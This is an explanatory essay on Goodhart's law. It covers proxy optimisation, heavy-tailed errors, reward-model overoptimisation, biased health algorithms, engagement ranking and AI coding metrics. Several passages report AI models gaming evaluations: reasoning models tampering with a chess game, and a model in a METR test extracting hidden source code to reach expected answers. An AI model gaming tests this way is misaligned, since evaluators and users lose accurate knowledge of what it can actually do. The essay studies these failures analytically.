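From 2 to 5 the proxy and the true value rise together. A manager who had observed only this range would have good evidence that the proxy works, and within that range she would be right. Beyond 5 the true value falls, slowly at first. The move from 9 to 10 loses 0.84, more than three times what the whole move from 2 to 5 gained.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and true value rises continuously with each. Resources are limited, increasing any attribute uses some of them, and each attribute has a minimum level. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. An optimiser then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resource limit allows.

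If this process settles, every ignored attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce an ignored attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum. In the example, any money still spent on b could go to a instead.

How much harm this does depends on how far b can fall. In the table b can't fall below zero, so the true value never falls below 3.16. Suppose instead that the true value is −2⁻ᵃ − 2⁻ᵇ, which allows b to be negative, as a bank balance can be, and that a and b still add up to 10. The best division is again five each, for a value of about −0.06. Fully optimising a lowers the value to about −1 if b can fall only to zero, about −32 if b can fall to −5, and about −1,024 if b can fall to −10.

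Under the main theorem, the loss can grow in this way if, for every level of value, however low, the set of feasible states worth at least that much is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Fully optimising any incomplete proxy then pushes the true value below any given level, provided that an ignored attribute has a low enough floor. The compactness condition is also necessary. Diminishing returns are one way to meet it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition of that kind.

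An incomplete proxy does no harm when the goods it counts are perfect substitutes for the goods it ignores. If the true value were a + b, for example, moving the whole budget to a would lose no value, because a unit of a would always make up for a unit of b. Few people would say that speed is a perfect substitute for safety, or this year's output for the condition of the machines.

The theorem is less worrying for goods that can't fall far below their present level. A stock of repair kits can't drop below zero, so a firm that stops making them loses only what the kits were worth. The theorem is more worrying for debts, pollution or public trust, which can get much worse than they are now. The model also assumes that the optimiser continues until it can't improve the proxy any further, but real managers often stop sooner because they notice the damage or run out of time.

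Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to have the optimiser hold every attribute the proxy ignores at its present level, so that any gain in a properly built proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of those attributes. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy. At a = 2 and b = 8, another unit of budget is worth about twice as much spent on a as on b, so a proxy that counts only a is good for the moment. At a = 5 and b = 5, another unit is worth the same spent on either, and the person in charge should stop the optimiser. This is the same rule of equal marginal returns used to divide the trucks between two departments. Revising the proxy works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and leaves them able to change its instructions. Without any assumption about waste,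 the only plan guaranteed to do no harm is to switch the optimiser off at once.

### How large the errors can be

Most proxies measure the goal with some error. Let M be the proxy, G the goal and ξ the error, so that M = G + ξ and a positive error means the proxy overstates the option's value. When someone selects the options with the highest M, the result depends mainly on how common very large errors are.

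Start with a goal and an error that are independent and normally distributed around zero. An option with score m then has an expected true value of

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

With equal variances this is m/2, so the true gain from selection is half the apparent gain. Suppose a firm has a large number of proposals, and both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 10. The top 1 per cent by score have an average score of 37.7 and an average true value of 18.8. This is less than the scores suggested but still a good result, since selecting with a perfect measure would have given an average true value of only 26.7. The top 0.01 per cent have an average score of 56.0 and an average true value of 28.0, so stricter selection continues to increase the true value.

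In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extended this to normal errors that are correlated with the goal. (They reverse the relation between M and G at one point, but their theorems use the form given here.) If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the fraction of a high score due to the goal becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 2 and b = 1, this is two-thirds when c is zero and three-quarters when c is −0.5. The fraction rises as c falls if the goal varies more than the error.

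Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but many real quantities don't behave like that. The next table compares three kinds of error, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1, in an invented case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the exponential error, the chance of exceeding a given size falls by about 63 per cent for each further 0.1. With the power-law error, doubling the size divides the chance by eight, however large the error already is.

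| Options chosen | Average true value, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

With the normal error, stricter selection keeps helping a little. With the exponential error, it stops helping once the chosen scores are all above 1, because any further increase in the score comes from error alone. With the power-law error, stricter selection makes the result worse. An option with a score of 100 must have an error between 99 and 100. Errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally common, so the score gives almost no evidence about the true value, and the average true value of the chosen options drifts back towards 0.50, the average the firm would get by choosing at random.

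The correlation between proxy and goal over all the options would not have revealed which proxy eventually does harm. It is 0.96 with the power-law error and 0.94 with the exponential one, so the harmful proxy looks slightly better.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved results of this kind for several distributions. They also suggested how selective one can safely be when the error may have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are fairly common. If the correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.9, the limit is the top 49 per cent. At 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough. For the power-law column, the rule would stop at the top 30 per cent, although the average true value keeps rising until about the top 8 per cent.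 The rule is far too strict for normal errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the proxy becomes useless, and strong when it becomes harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) define these terms differently. They call the law weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong only if the goal falls to its minimum. They call it benign if the goal still rises to its maximum while its correlation with the proxy, among the chosen options, shrinks to zero.

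| Goal and error | Effect of ever stricter selection | 2024 name | 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Goal keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, exponential error | Goal stops rising | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, power-law error | Goal rises, then falls back to its original average | Strong | Weak |
| Largest errors fall on the worst options | Goal can fall to its minimum or without limit | Strong or "infinite" | Strong |

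Height in basketball illustrates the benign case. Height helps, and a league that selects for it gets better players, but among professionals, who are all very tall, the remaining differences in height are a poor guide to who plays best.

The first three rows assume that the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case where the error depends on the goal. At every level of the goal, the error averages zero and has the same variance, but very large errors are more common among worse options. Selecting for the highest scores then picks out the worst options, and the average value of the goal falls without limit. A lender who ranks firms by reported profit could face a mild version of this if the firms in most trouble are also the most likely to report profits with very large errors.

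In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal can't be negative and strict selection drives its average to zero. They found that this happens faster when the error has a lighter tail, which seems to contradict the earlier results. They get this result because they hold the minimum score fixed, and fewer options reach a given score when the tail is lighter, so the selection is stricter. If they held the share of options chosen fixed instead, the difference would disappear, because under extreme selection the average goal in their model roughly equals that share, whatever the tail.

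### Programs that learn from a reward

AI researchers have tested these ideas on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward is usually a proxy for what the designer wants. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to count how often optimising such a proxy goes wrong. The researchers built small artificial worlds, such as grids with at most 14 squares on a side and random networks of up to 512 states. For each world they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make a series of proxies increasingly distant from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy progressively harder.

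In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose to a peak and then fell. That percentage applies only to the mixture of worlds and proxies tested. Real designers don't make proxies by adding random numbers, and their mistakes could be milder or worse. Still, the experiments showed that the pattern can occur without a clever opponent or an unusual world.

The geometric explanation represents each policy, or way of behaving, as a point that records how often the program takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a shape with flat sides, and the total reward is a linear function of the point. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear programming problem, like the workshop's choice between pumps and kits.

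A two-dimensional example shows how the true reward can peak and then fall while the proxy keeps rising. Let x and y be two amounts that can't be negative and can't add up to more than 10. The true reward is x + 2y and the proxy is 2x + y. Starting from zero, the program increases the proxy most steeply by adding two units of x for each unit of y. Both rewards rise until the program reaches the limit at x = 6.67 and y = 3.33, where the true reward is 13.3 and the proxy is 16.7. The program can now increase the proxy only by exchanging y for x. Each unit exchanged adds 1 to the proxy and takes 1 from the true reward. At x = 10, the proxy reaches 20 and the true reward has fallen to 10.

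The proxy was at an angle of about 37 degrees to the true reward, which was close enough while the program could move freely. The harm began when the program met a constraint. A program under stronger optimisation meets more constraints, and the more it has to turn at each one, the greater the risk that the true reward falls. A smaller angle between the proxy and the true reward reduces this risk.

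Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for stopping early. The designer sets an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The program stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below the sine of that limit times its gain in the steepest direction. With a limit of 37 degrees, the example's program stops when it reaches the constraint. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment.

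However, stopping early lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the size and type of world. The rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the given angle might fall, although most of the others would still be rising. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping would have lost a sixth of the reward with no benefit. The designer also has to know the angle, because the rule may give no protection if her limit is too small.

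The same problem arises in training language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising too far against a reward model. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. As they optimised answers for a proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. The fall was gentler when the proxy was larger or had been trained on more data.

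In one method, they generated many answers and kept the one the proxy rated highest. The gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far the answers had moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the proxy reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. But the gold model was itself a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment measured how far one model's scores drifted from another's.

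Gao and colleagues gave answer length as an example of a causal failure. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to favour length, and the language model then produces long answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial failures, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

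Developers usually try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 result by Thomas Kwa and colleagues that shows a limit of this method. If the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, there is always some policy that gets a very high proxy reward for a small penalty while achieving little of what people want. Suppose the original model would produce a useless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives that answer a score of 10,000. A policy that produces it 1 per cent of the time gains 100 points on average, even if its other answers are no better than before. The standard penalty, which compares the policy's probabilities with the original model's, is only about 0.08 before the developer multiplies it by a chosen strength.

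In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) used the work on error tails to argue much more broadly that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences have many dimensions that no formula covers and the error can grow along any of them. Nobody can write the goal down, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or locate the breaking point in advance. They therefore called for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

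Their point about the breaking point is well supported. In the table of three errors, the averages at the top 10 per cent were 0.91, 0.90 and 0.92, so ordinary data may reveal little of the difference between them. The claim about the default is weaker. They acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular distributions, and not knowing the tail of an error isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. They also cite an experiment in which reasoning models such as o3, told to beat a strong chess program, often tampered with the game when they inferred that they couldn't win by legal moves. The experiment shows that capable systems find loopholes that earlier ones missed, but not that further optimisation makes the results worse without limit.

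### When stronger optimisation is safe

Most proxies are useful, or people would have stopped using them. Firms choose suppliers by price and delivery time, and universities admit students by their marks, and both usually do better than they would by choosing at random. The theory is consistent with this. In every column of the table of three errors, even the strictest selection does better than random choice, and the true reward never fell in four-fifths of the reinforcement-learning experiments.

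Stronger optimisation sometimes helps. If both the goal and the proxy's error follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that when the goal's tail is heavier, the proxy tracks the goal almost perfectly among the highest-scoring options. An investor looking for the one company in a thousand that will grow a hundredfold should therefore be very selective, provided that enormous successes are more common than enormous scoring errors.

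Optimising a proxy more strongly is safe only under fairly demanding conditions. Very large errors must be rarer than very large true values, or at least rare enough that a high score is still good evidence of a high true value. The goods that the proxy ignores must not compete with the ones it counts, unless something else protects them. Whatever raises the proxy must also advance the goal. Anyone who could manipulate the proxy must have little to gain by doing so, which studies of real organisations can help to check. A proxy that has met these conditions over its past range of values may stop meeting them when it is pushed outside that range.

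Someone who is unsure of a proxy can optimise it less. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilisation, which starts from a set of options whose proxy scores are trustworthy on average and picks at random from the top fraction f by score. If the average error over the whole set is at most c, the expected error of the choice is at most c/f, because in the worst case all of the error lies in the top fraction. With c = 0.1, the limit is 1 when choosing from the top 10 per cent and 10 when choosing from the top 1 per cent.

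Whether this caution helps depends on the tail of the error distribution, which the chooser doesn't know. In the firm with normal errors, choosing from the top 1 per cent instead of the top 0.01 per cent reduces the average true value by about a third, from 28.0 to 18.8. With the power-law error, the same change raises it from 0.61 to 0.85. The method also needs a trustworthy set of options to start from. Past decisions are an obvious choice, but they may include few of the options that made optimisation attractive.

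Where mistakes are reversible, a firm can learn about extreme proxy scores by tightening its selection in small steps. After each step, it can measure the goal directly for a sample of what it chose, and loosen the selection if the average falls. This works for a buyer of spare parts, who loses only one order to a poor choice, but not for the engineer of a dam, who can't reverse a failure. It may also fail where staff need a year to work out how to raise their scores, because the average may not fall until well after the firm has tightened the rule again.

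## Proxies in use: organisations, health care, social media and software

People can adapt to a new rule almost at once. Hamming, who ran a computing centre at Bell Telephone Laboratories, decided that small jobs, mostly program tests, deserved regular and dependable service. He reserved an hour each morning and each afternoon for jobs of three minutes or less, and anyone who ran over five minutes lost the machine. People with ten-minute jobs split them into three pieces of a little over three minutes, safely under the five-minute cutoff, and had a different person run each one. The pieces needed as much computing as the whole job and more loading and unloading, so the rule increased the load on the input and output equipment.

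Hamming had a similar story about the Navy, which inspected its ships on a regular schedule, one feature at a time. A captain would prepare the ship and crew for the next inspection and largely neglect everything else. Suppose inspectors check one of six features every two months, and the crew keeps each one in order only for the month of its inspection. The ship passes six inspections a year but never has more than one feature ready on any day. War games had to use the reported figures, because nobody would have believed any others, so officers were trained to command an idealised fleet. Hamming thought random inspections would help a bit, but a retired captain told him that any competent air base commander would see an inspection team coming on radar.

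As a company director, Hamming found that a computer factory was making its quarterly shipments by taking parts from machines further back on the production line. The workers then spent weeks fixing those machines, and he never managed to stop the practice.

Hamming told these anecdotes to make a point to engineering students. They show that people respond to measures in this way, but not how often, or whether the rules did more harm than good. The three-minute rule may have been worth keeping if most jobs in those two hours really were small.

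He also thought that people choose the wrong measures because they confuse accuracy with relevance. They prefer a firm measurement such as height to a soft one such as a social attitude, even when the soft one is closer to the goal. Final exams mostly test training rather than education because training is easier to mark. Suppose one test of job applicants gives the same score every time but has a correlation of only 0.4 with job performance, while another varies from day to day but has a correlation of 0.7. If scores and performance are normally distributed, the top 1 per cent on the repeatable test will on average perform about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1 per cent on the variable test about 1.9.

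When a score improves and the goal doesn't, the measure may have been the wrong target, which can do harm even if nobody reacts to it. People may also have gamed the measure, as Hamming's users did, and as gasoline dealers could by buying more gasoline than they needed in order to protect their future allotments. Or the gain may be real, but a bottleneck at a later stage of the work keeps it from advancing the goal. The four mechanisms of Goodhart's law cover wrong targets and gaming. A bottleneck needs a different remedy, because a better measure won't by itself add capacity where the work is piling up.

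### Predicting cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so they use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm, using the records of about 43,500 White and 6,100 Black patients at an academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

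The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But Black patients had less access to care, and cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. For example, if each illness led to $2,000 of treatment a year for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, a programme that took everyone with an expected cost of at least $8,000 would accept White patients with four illnesses but Black patients only with five. Better forecasts would not help in this example, because the forecasts are already exactly right for both groups. The real forecasts were also equally good for Black and White patients, according to a later reanalysis, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*.

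Obermeyer and colleagues calculated the effect of a correction in more than one way, with quite different results. They first simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The share of Black patients who get help is much smaller, because only the top 3 per cent of scores qualified automatically. They also trained new algorithms on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

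The increase from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent is the better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target, because the simulated replacement used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a working programme has to predict. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer to test an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. It removed 84 per cent of the excess illness among Black patients at the same score.

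*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. That caution is fair for other algorithms, but the manufacturer of this one found the same bias in its own records of about 3.7 million patients.

The later paper *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that when an algorithm predicts a proxy, giving it more information about each patient can make its choices worse. A designer should leave out a fact if, with the other facts held constant, it is associated with a higher value of the proxy and a lower value of the goal, or the reverse. Suppose people who live far from a hospital are slightly sicker than average but visit less often, and so cost less. Adding distance to the model would improve its forecasts of cost, but would also make it rank some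 of the sickest patients lower.

The reanalysis tested a method for detecting a biased target from a small sample, here 1,024 patients. It compared total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic illnesses as possible targets. A hospital could use such a method to check a target with records from few patients, but someone would still have to think of the alternatives and collect data on them.

This is the clearest case of a wrong target in the section. Patients had no evident reason to run up medical bills to raise a risk score, so gaming explains little or nothing. The shortage of places explains why some sick patients missed out, but not why Black patients had to be sicker to get in. The corrected target is still a proxy, because the programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and someone with five well-controlled illnesses may benefit less than someone with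 two uncontrolled ones.

### What users click on and what they say they want

A social media company wants to keep its users entertained so that they see more advertisements. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this goal is too general to determine which post to show a particular user next. Companies therefore rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes likes, replies, shares and time spent looking. Engagement is a fairly close proxy for what an advertising business wants, but it may be a poorer one for what its users want.

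Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. The table gives the average difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

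| What users rated | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

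If the ratings were normally distributed, a random tweet from the engagement feed would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63 per cent of the time, and more welcome about 52 per cent of the time. Engagement was therefore a weak but positive proxy for users' wishes overall, although users found the political tweets it selected less welcome than the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether users come back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

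The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and took the top ten of the roughly 20 tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but most of the improvement came from showing users fewer tweets by their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Such a feed could therefore reinforce users' existing beliefs more than the engagement feed does, which matters if the aim is a better-informed public as well as satisfied users.

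The simulation used a pool of only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so many tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the extra exposure to the user's own side.

The wrong target explains the political results better than gaming or a bottleneck. No later stage held back tweets that users wanted. Writers may have learned that anger gets them more readers, but the audit could not measure this because it compared two selections from tweets that already existed. If writers had learned it, the chronological feed would have become angrier too, and the comparison would understate the ranking's full effect. The audit also covered only a single moment in each user's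 feed, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that the ranking had no significant effect on users' political hostility over up to three months.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a later study, offers a possible reason why engagement and users' wishes diverge. The researchers found that the feed amplified posts that conflicted with many users' values, particularly Democrats' values. Democrats may reply to such posts to argue with them, and the algorithm then selects more of these posts because it is trained to treat a reply as a sign of interest. The divergence would then arise without anyone gaming the algorithm, since the users mean what they write. The researchers say they have not yet tested this explanation causally.

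Other experiments suggest that companies could rank posts differently. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose which values they wanted their feeds to favour, and a language model labelled the posts. The resulting order had no correlation with the engagement order, so engagement is a poor measure of those values, but this doesn't show that it works against them. Northwestern University (2026) reported a two-month experiment with about 20 million posts, in which one feed gave less prominence to the heaviest posters and to toxic posts. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much. If that holds elsewhere, much of the toxic material in an engagement feed adds little to users' enjoyment, but this doesn't show how the change would affect a company's income.

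### Doubling the number of pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI tools to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which other people normally review before it is merged into the main version.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI was probably responsible for only part of this rise. The main estimate, which compares developers within the same month, is that AI use had raised output by 46 per cent by the end of the study. The size of the effect is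 uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

An engineer under such a target could split one change into two, as Hamming's users split their jobs. He et al. looked for this and found little sign of it. The announcement was associated with a rise of only about 10 per cent, and the larger gains came after each developer started using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting would have made it smaller. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

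The size of the changes is weaker evidence than it would have been a few years ago, because AI tools can produce extra lines with almost no effort. An engineer could now split a task in two and still submit two long pull requests. The timing is more convincing, since people who game a target have no reason to wait until they have used a tool for nine months. But He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

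The clearest problem was in review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated review, whose coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests.

| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
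| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

The table combines the study's percentages with the growth in volume, so its figures are approximate. People were reviewing more code than before, but the number of pull requests nobody looked at had grown about ninefold, and the company's target didn't measure either change.

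It is less clear whether the whole company ended up worse off. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes more often than new features did. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but such checks miss slow damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain because nobody understands it. The results therefore fit a bottleneck well but gaming poorly. The measure was incomplete because it counted the extra code but not the thinner review, yet there is no evidence so far that pursuing it lowered the company's real output.

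*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research and development projects outside the company. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it. Among "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before these tools were in use.

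### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether more code leads to more finished software. They studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool: those that complete a line of code, those that work alongside the developer, and those that work alone.

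| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain from the tools is 180 per cent when measured by commits but 30 per cent when measured by releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other.

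A simplified version of their model, with equal weights and a single stage, shows how strong this limit is. Let a be the code that arrives and h the human effort available to review and finish it, both starting at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½a⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If the code increases tenfold, output rises by 26 per cent, and no further increase in code has a noticeable effect. But once there is ten times as much code, doubling human effort doubles output. A firm in this position would gain far more from another reviewer than from a faster way to write code.

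The same figures could arise without a bottleneck. Lines of code grew about six times as much as commits, so each commit became much longer, and some of the extra lines may do little. If a line or a commit is worth less than it used to be, counting them exaggerates progress even when reviewers have time to spare. The elasticity doesn't rule this out, because Demirer and colleagues estimated it with a model that assumes successive stages of production. Gaming is a less likely explanation, since these developers had no common target to meet.

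Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces for software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The researchers could not tell whether the additional apps were poor, which would make the number of apps a bad proxy for useful software, or whether people had not yet discovered the good ones, which would be another bottleneck. Their data also omit most software that firms build for their own use or sell to other firms, so they may miss some of the benefit.

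An AI model can also game a test of its own programming ability. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On some tasks the model exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know how much usable work the model will deliver, but it may understate what the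 model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks legitimately without the shortcut.

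## Conflicting measures of effectiveness and ways to combine them

Many decisions involve several measures that each capture something people want, and the option that scores best on one scores worse on another. Drivers, for example, want trips to be both fast and safe. Replacing a poor measure with a better one, as a hospital does when it ranks patients by illness instead of cost, does not resolve this kind of conflict. Someone has to decide how much of one thing is worth giving up for the other before a program can rank the options.

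### What Pareto efficiency can settle

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. An option is Pareto-efficient if no available option dominates it. Suppose McKean's machinery firm compares four ways to deliver a parcel of parts.

| Method | Cost | Days | Parcels damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | $6 | 4 | 2% |
| Own trucks | $9 | 2 | 1% |
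| Hired van | $10 | 3 | 2% |
| Air freight | $20 | 1 | 1% |

The firm can drop the hired van, because its own trucks are cheaper, faster and gentler. The other three methods are all efficient, and the test does not rank them. Air freight would still be efficient if it cost $1,000 a parcel, because no other method delivers in a day.

The test removes fewer options as the firm adds measures. If 100 options have unrelated rankings on the different measures, on average about 5 are efficient with two measures, 14 with three and 44 with five.

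Economists usually apply the Pareto idea to people instead of measures. In *Guidance for Decision*, a draft chapter for a handbook of systems analysis, Schwarz, Bowen and colleagues (1981) define a Pareto improvement as a change that benefits somebody in the community and harms nobody. Hardly any large public project meets that standard. A new airport, for example, will annoy somebody. Cost-benefit analysts therefore add up everyone's gains and losses in money, assuming that transfer payments can correct any unfairness. Schwarz and colleagues point out that there is often no satisfactory way to compensate the losers.

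An analyst can stop at the list of efficient options and let the customer choose. Hitch thought the analyst could sometimes do better, either by finding a common measure or by inventing an option that is nearly the best on every measure. If the machinery firm found a carrier that delivered in two days for $6.50 with 1 per cent damage, it would have little need to debate how much a day's faster delivery is worth.

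Some of the analysts who tried several criteria took a majority vote among the results, which Hitch called the fallacy of "misplaced democracy". A vote treats all criteria as equally important, and it may produce no winner. Suppose three options rank A, B, C on cost, B, C, A on speed and C, A, B on safety. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria.

### Weighted sums

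The usual way to get a single score is to multiply each measure by a weight and add the results. The machinery firm might add the cost in dollars to the delivery time in days, with a weight of 1 on each, and choose the lowest total. Rail scores 6 + 4 = 10 and the trucks score 9 + 2 = 11, so the firm chooses rail. If a clerk enters the time in hours and keeps the same weights, rail scores 6 + 96 = 102 and the trucks score 9 + 48 = 57, so the firm chooses the trucks.

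With a weight of 1, switching from days to hours raises the value of a day from $1 to $24, even though the deliveries haven't changed. To keep the original ranking, the clerk would also have to divide the weight by 24. A weight is therefore an exchange rate with its own units (here dollars per day), and an instruction to "weight cost and time equally" is meaningless until someone specifies the units. The trucks are the better choice if a day is worth more than $1.50.

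In cost-benefit analysis the weights are prices, plus a discount rate that sets the value of next year's costs and benefits relative to this year's. A benefit of $100 million that arrives in 50 years is worth $37 million today at a discount rate of 2 per cent, but only $3.4 million at 7 per cent. According to Schwarz and colleagues, analysts used 2 per cent for some water projects whose benefits were marginal and distant.

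Some analysts multiplied measures together instead of adding them. One such index for aircraft multiplied speed, reliability and payload, then divided by cost and by fuel consumption. Changing the units of speed multiplies every aircraft's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But the index still contains a rate of exchange, because it treats a 10 per cent gain in speed as exactly offsetting a 10 per cent rise in cost, whatever the aircraft is for.

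A weighted sum can also rule out a Pareto-efficient option whatever the weights. Suppose a council has one site and can build a library, a swimming pool, or a cramped building that holds a little of each. The library scores 10 for readers and 0 for swimmers, the pool scores 0 and 10, and the shared building scores 4 and 4. The shared building is Pareto-efficient, since the library is worse for swimmers and the pool is worse for readers, but under any weights either the library or the pool has a higher total.

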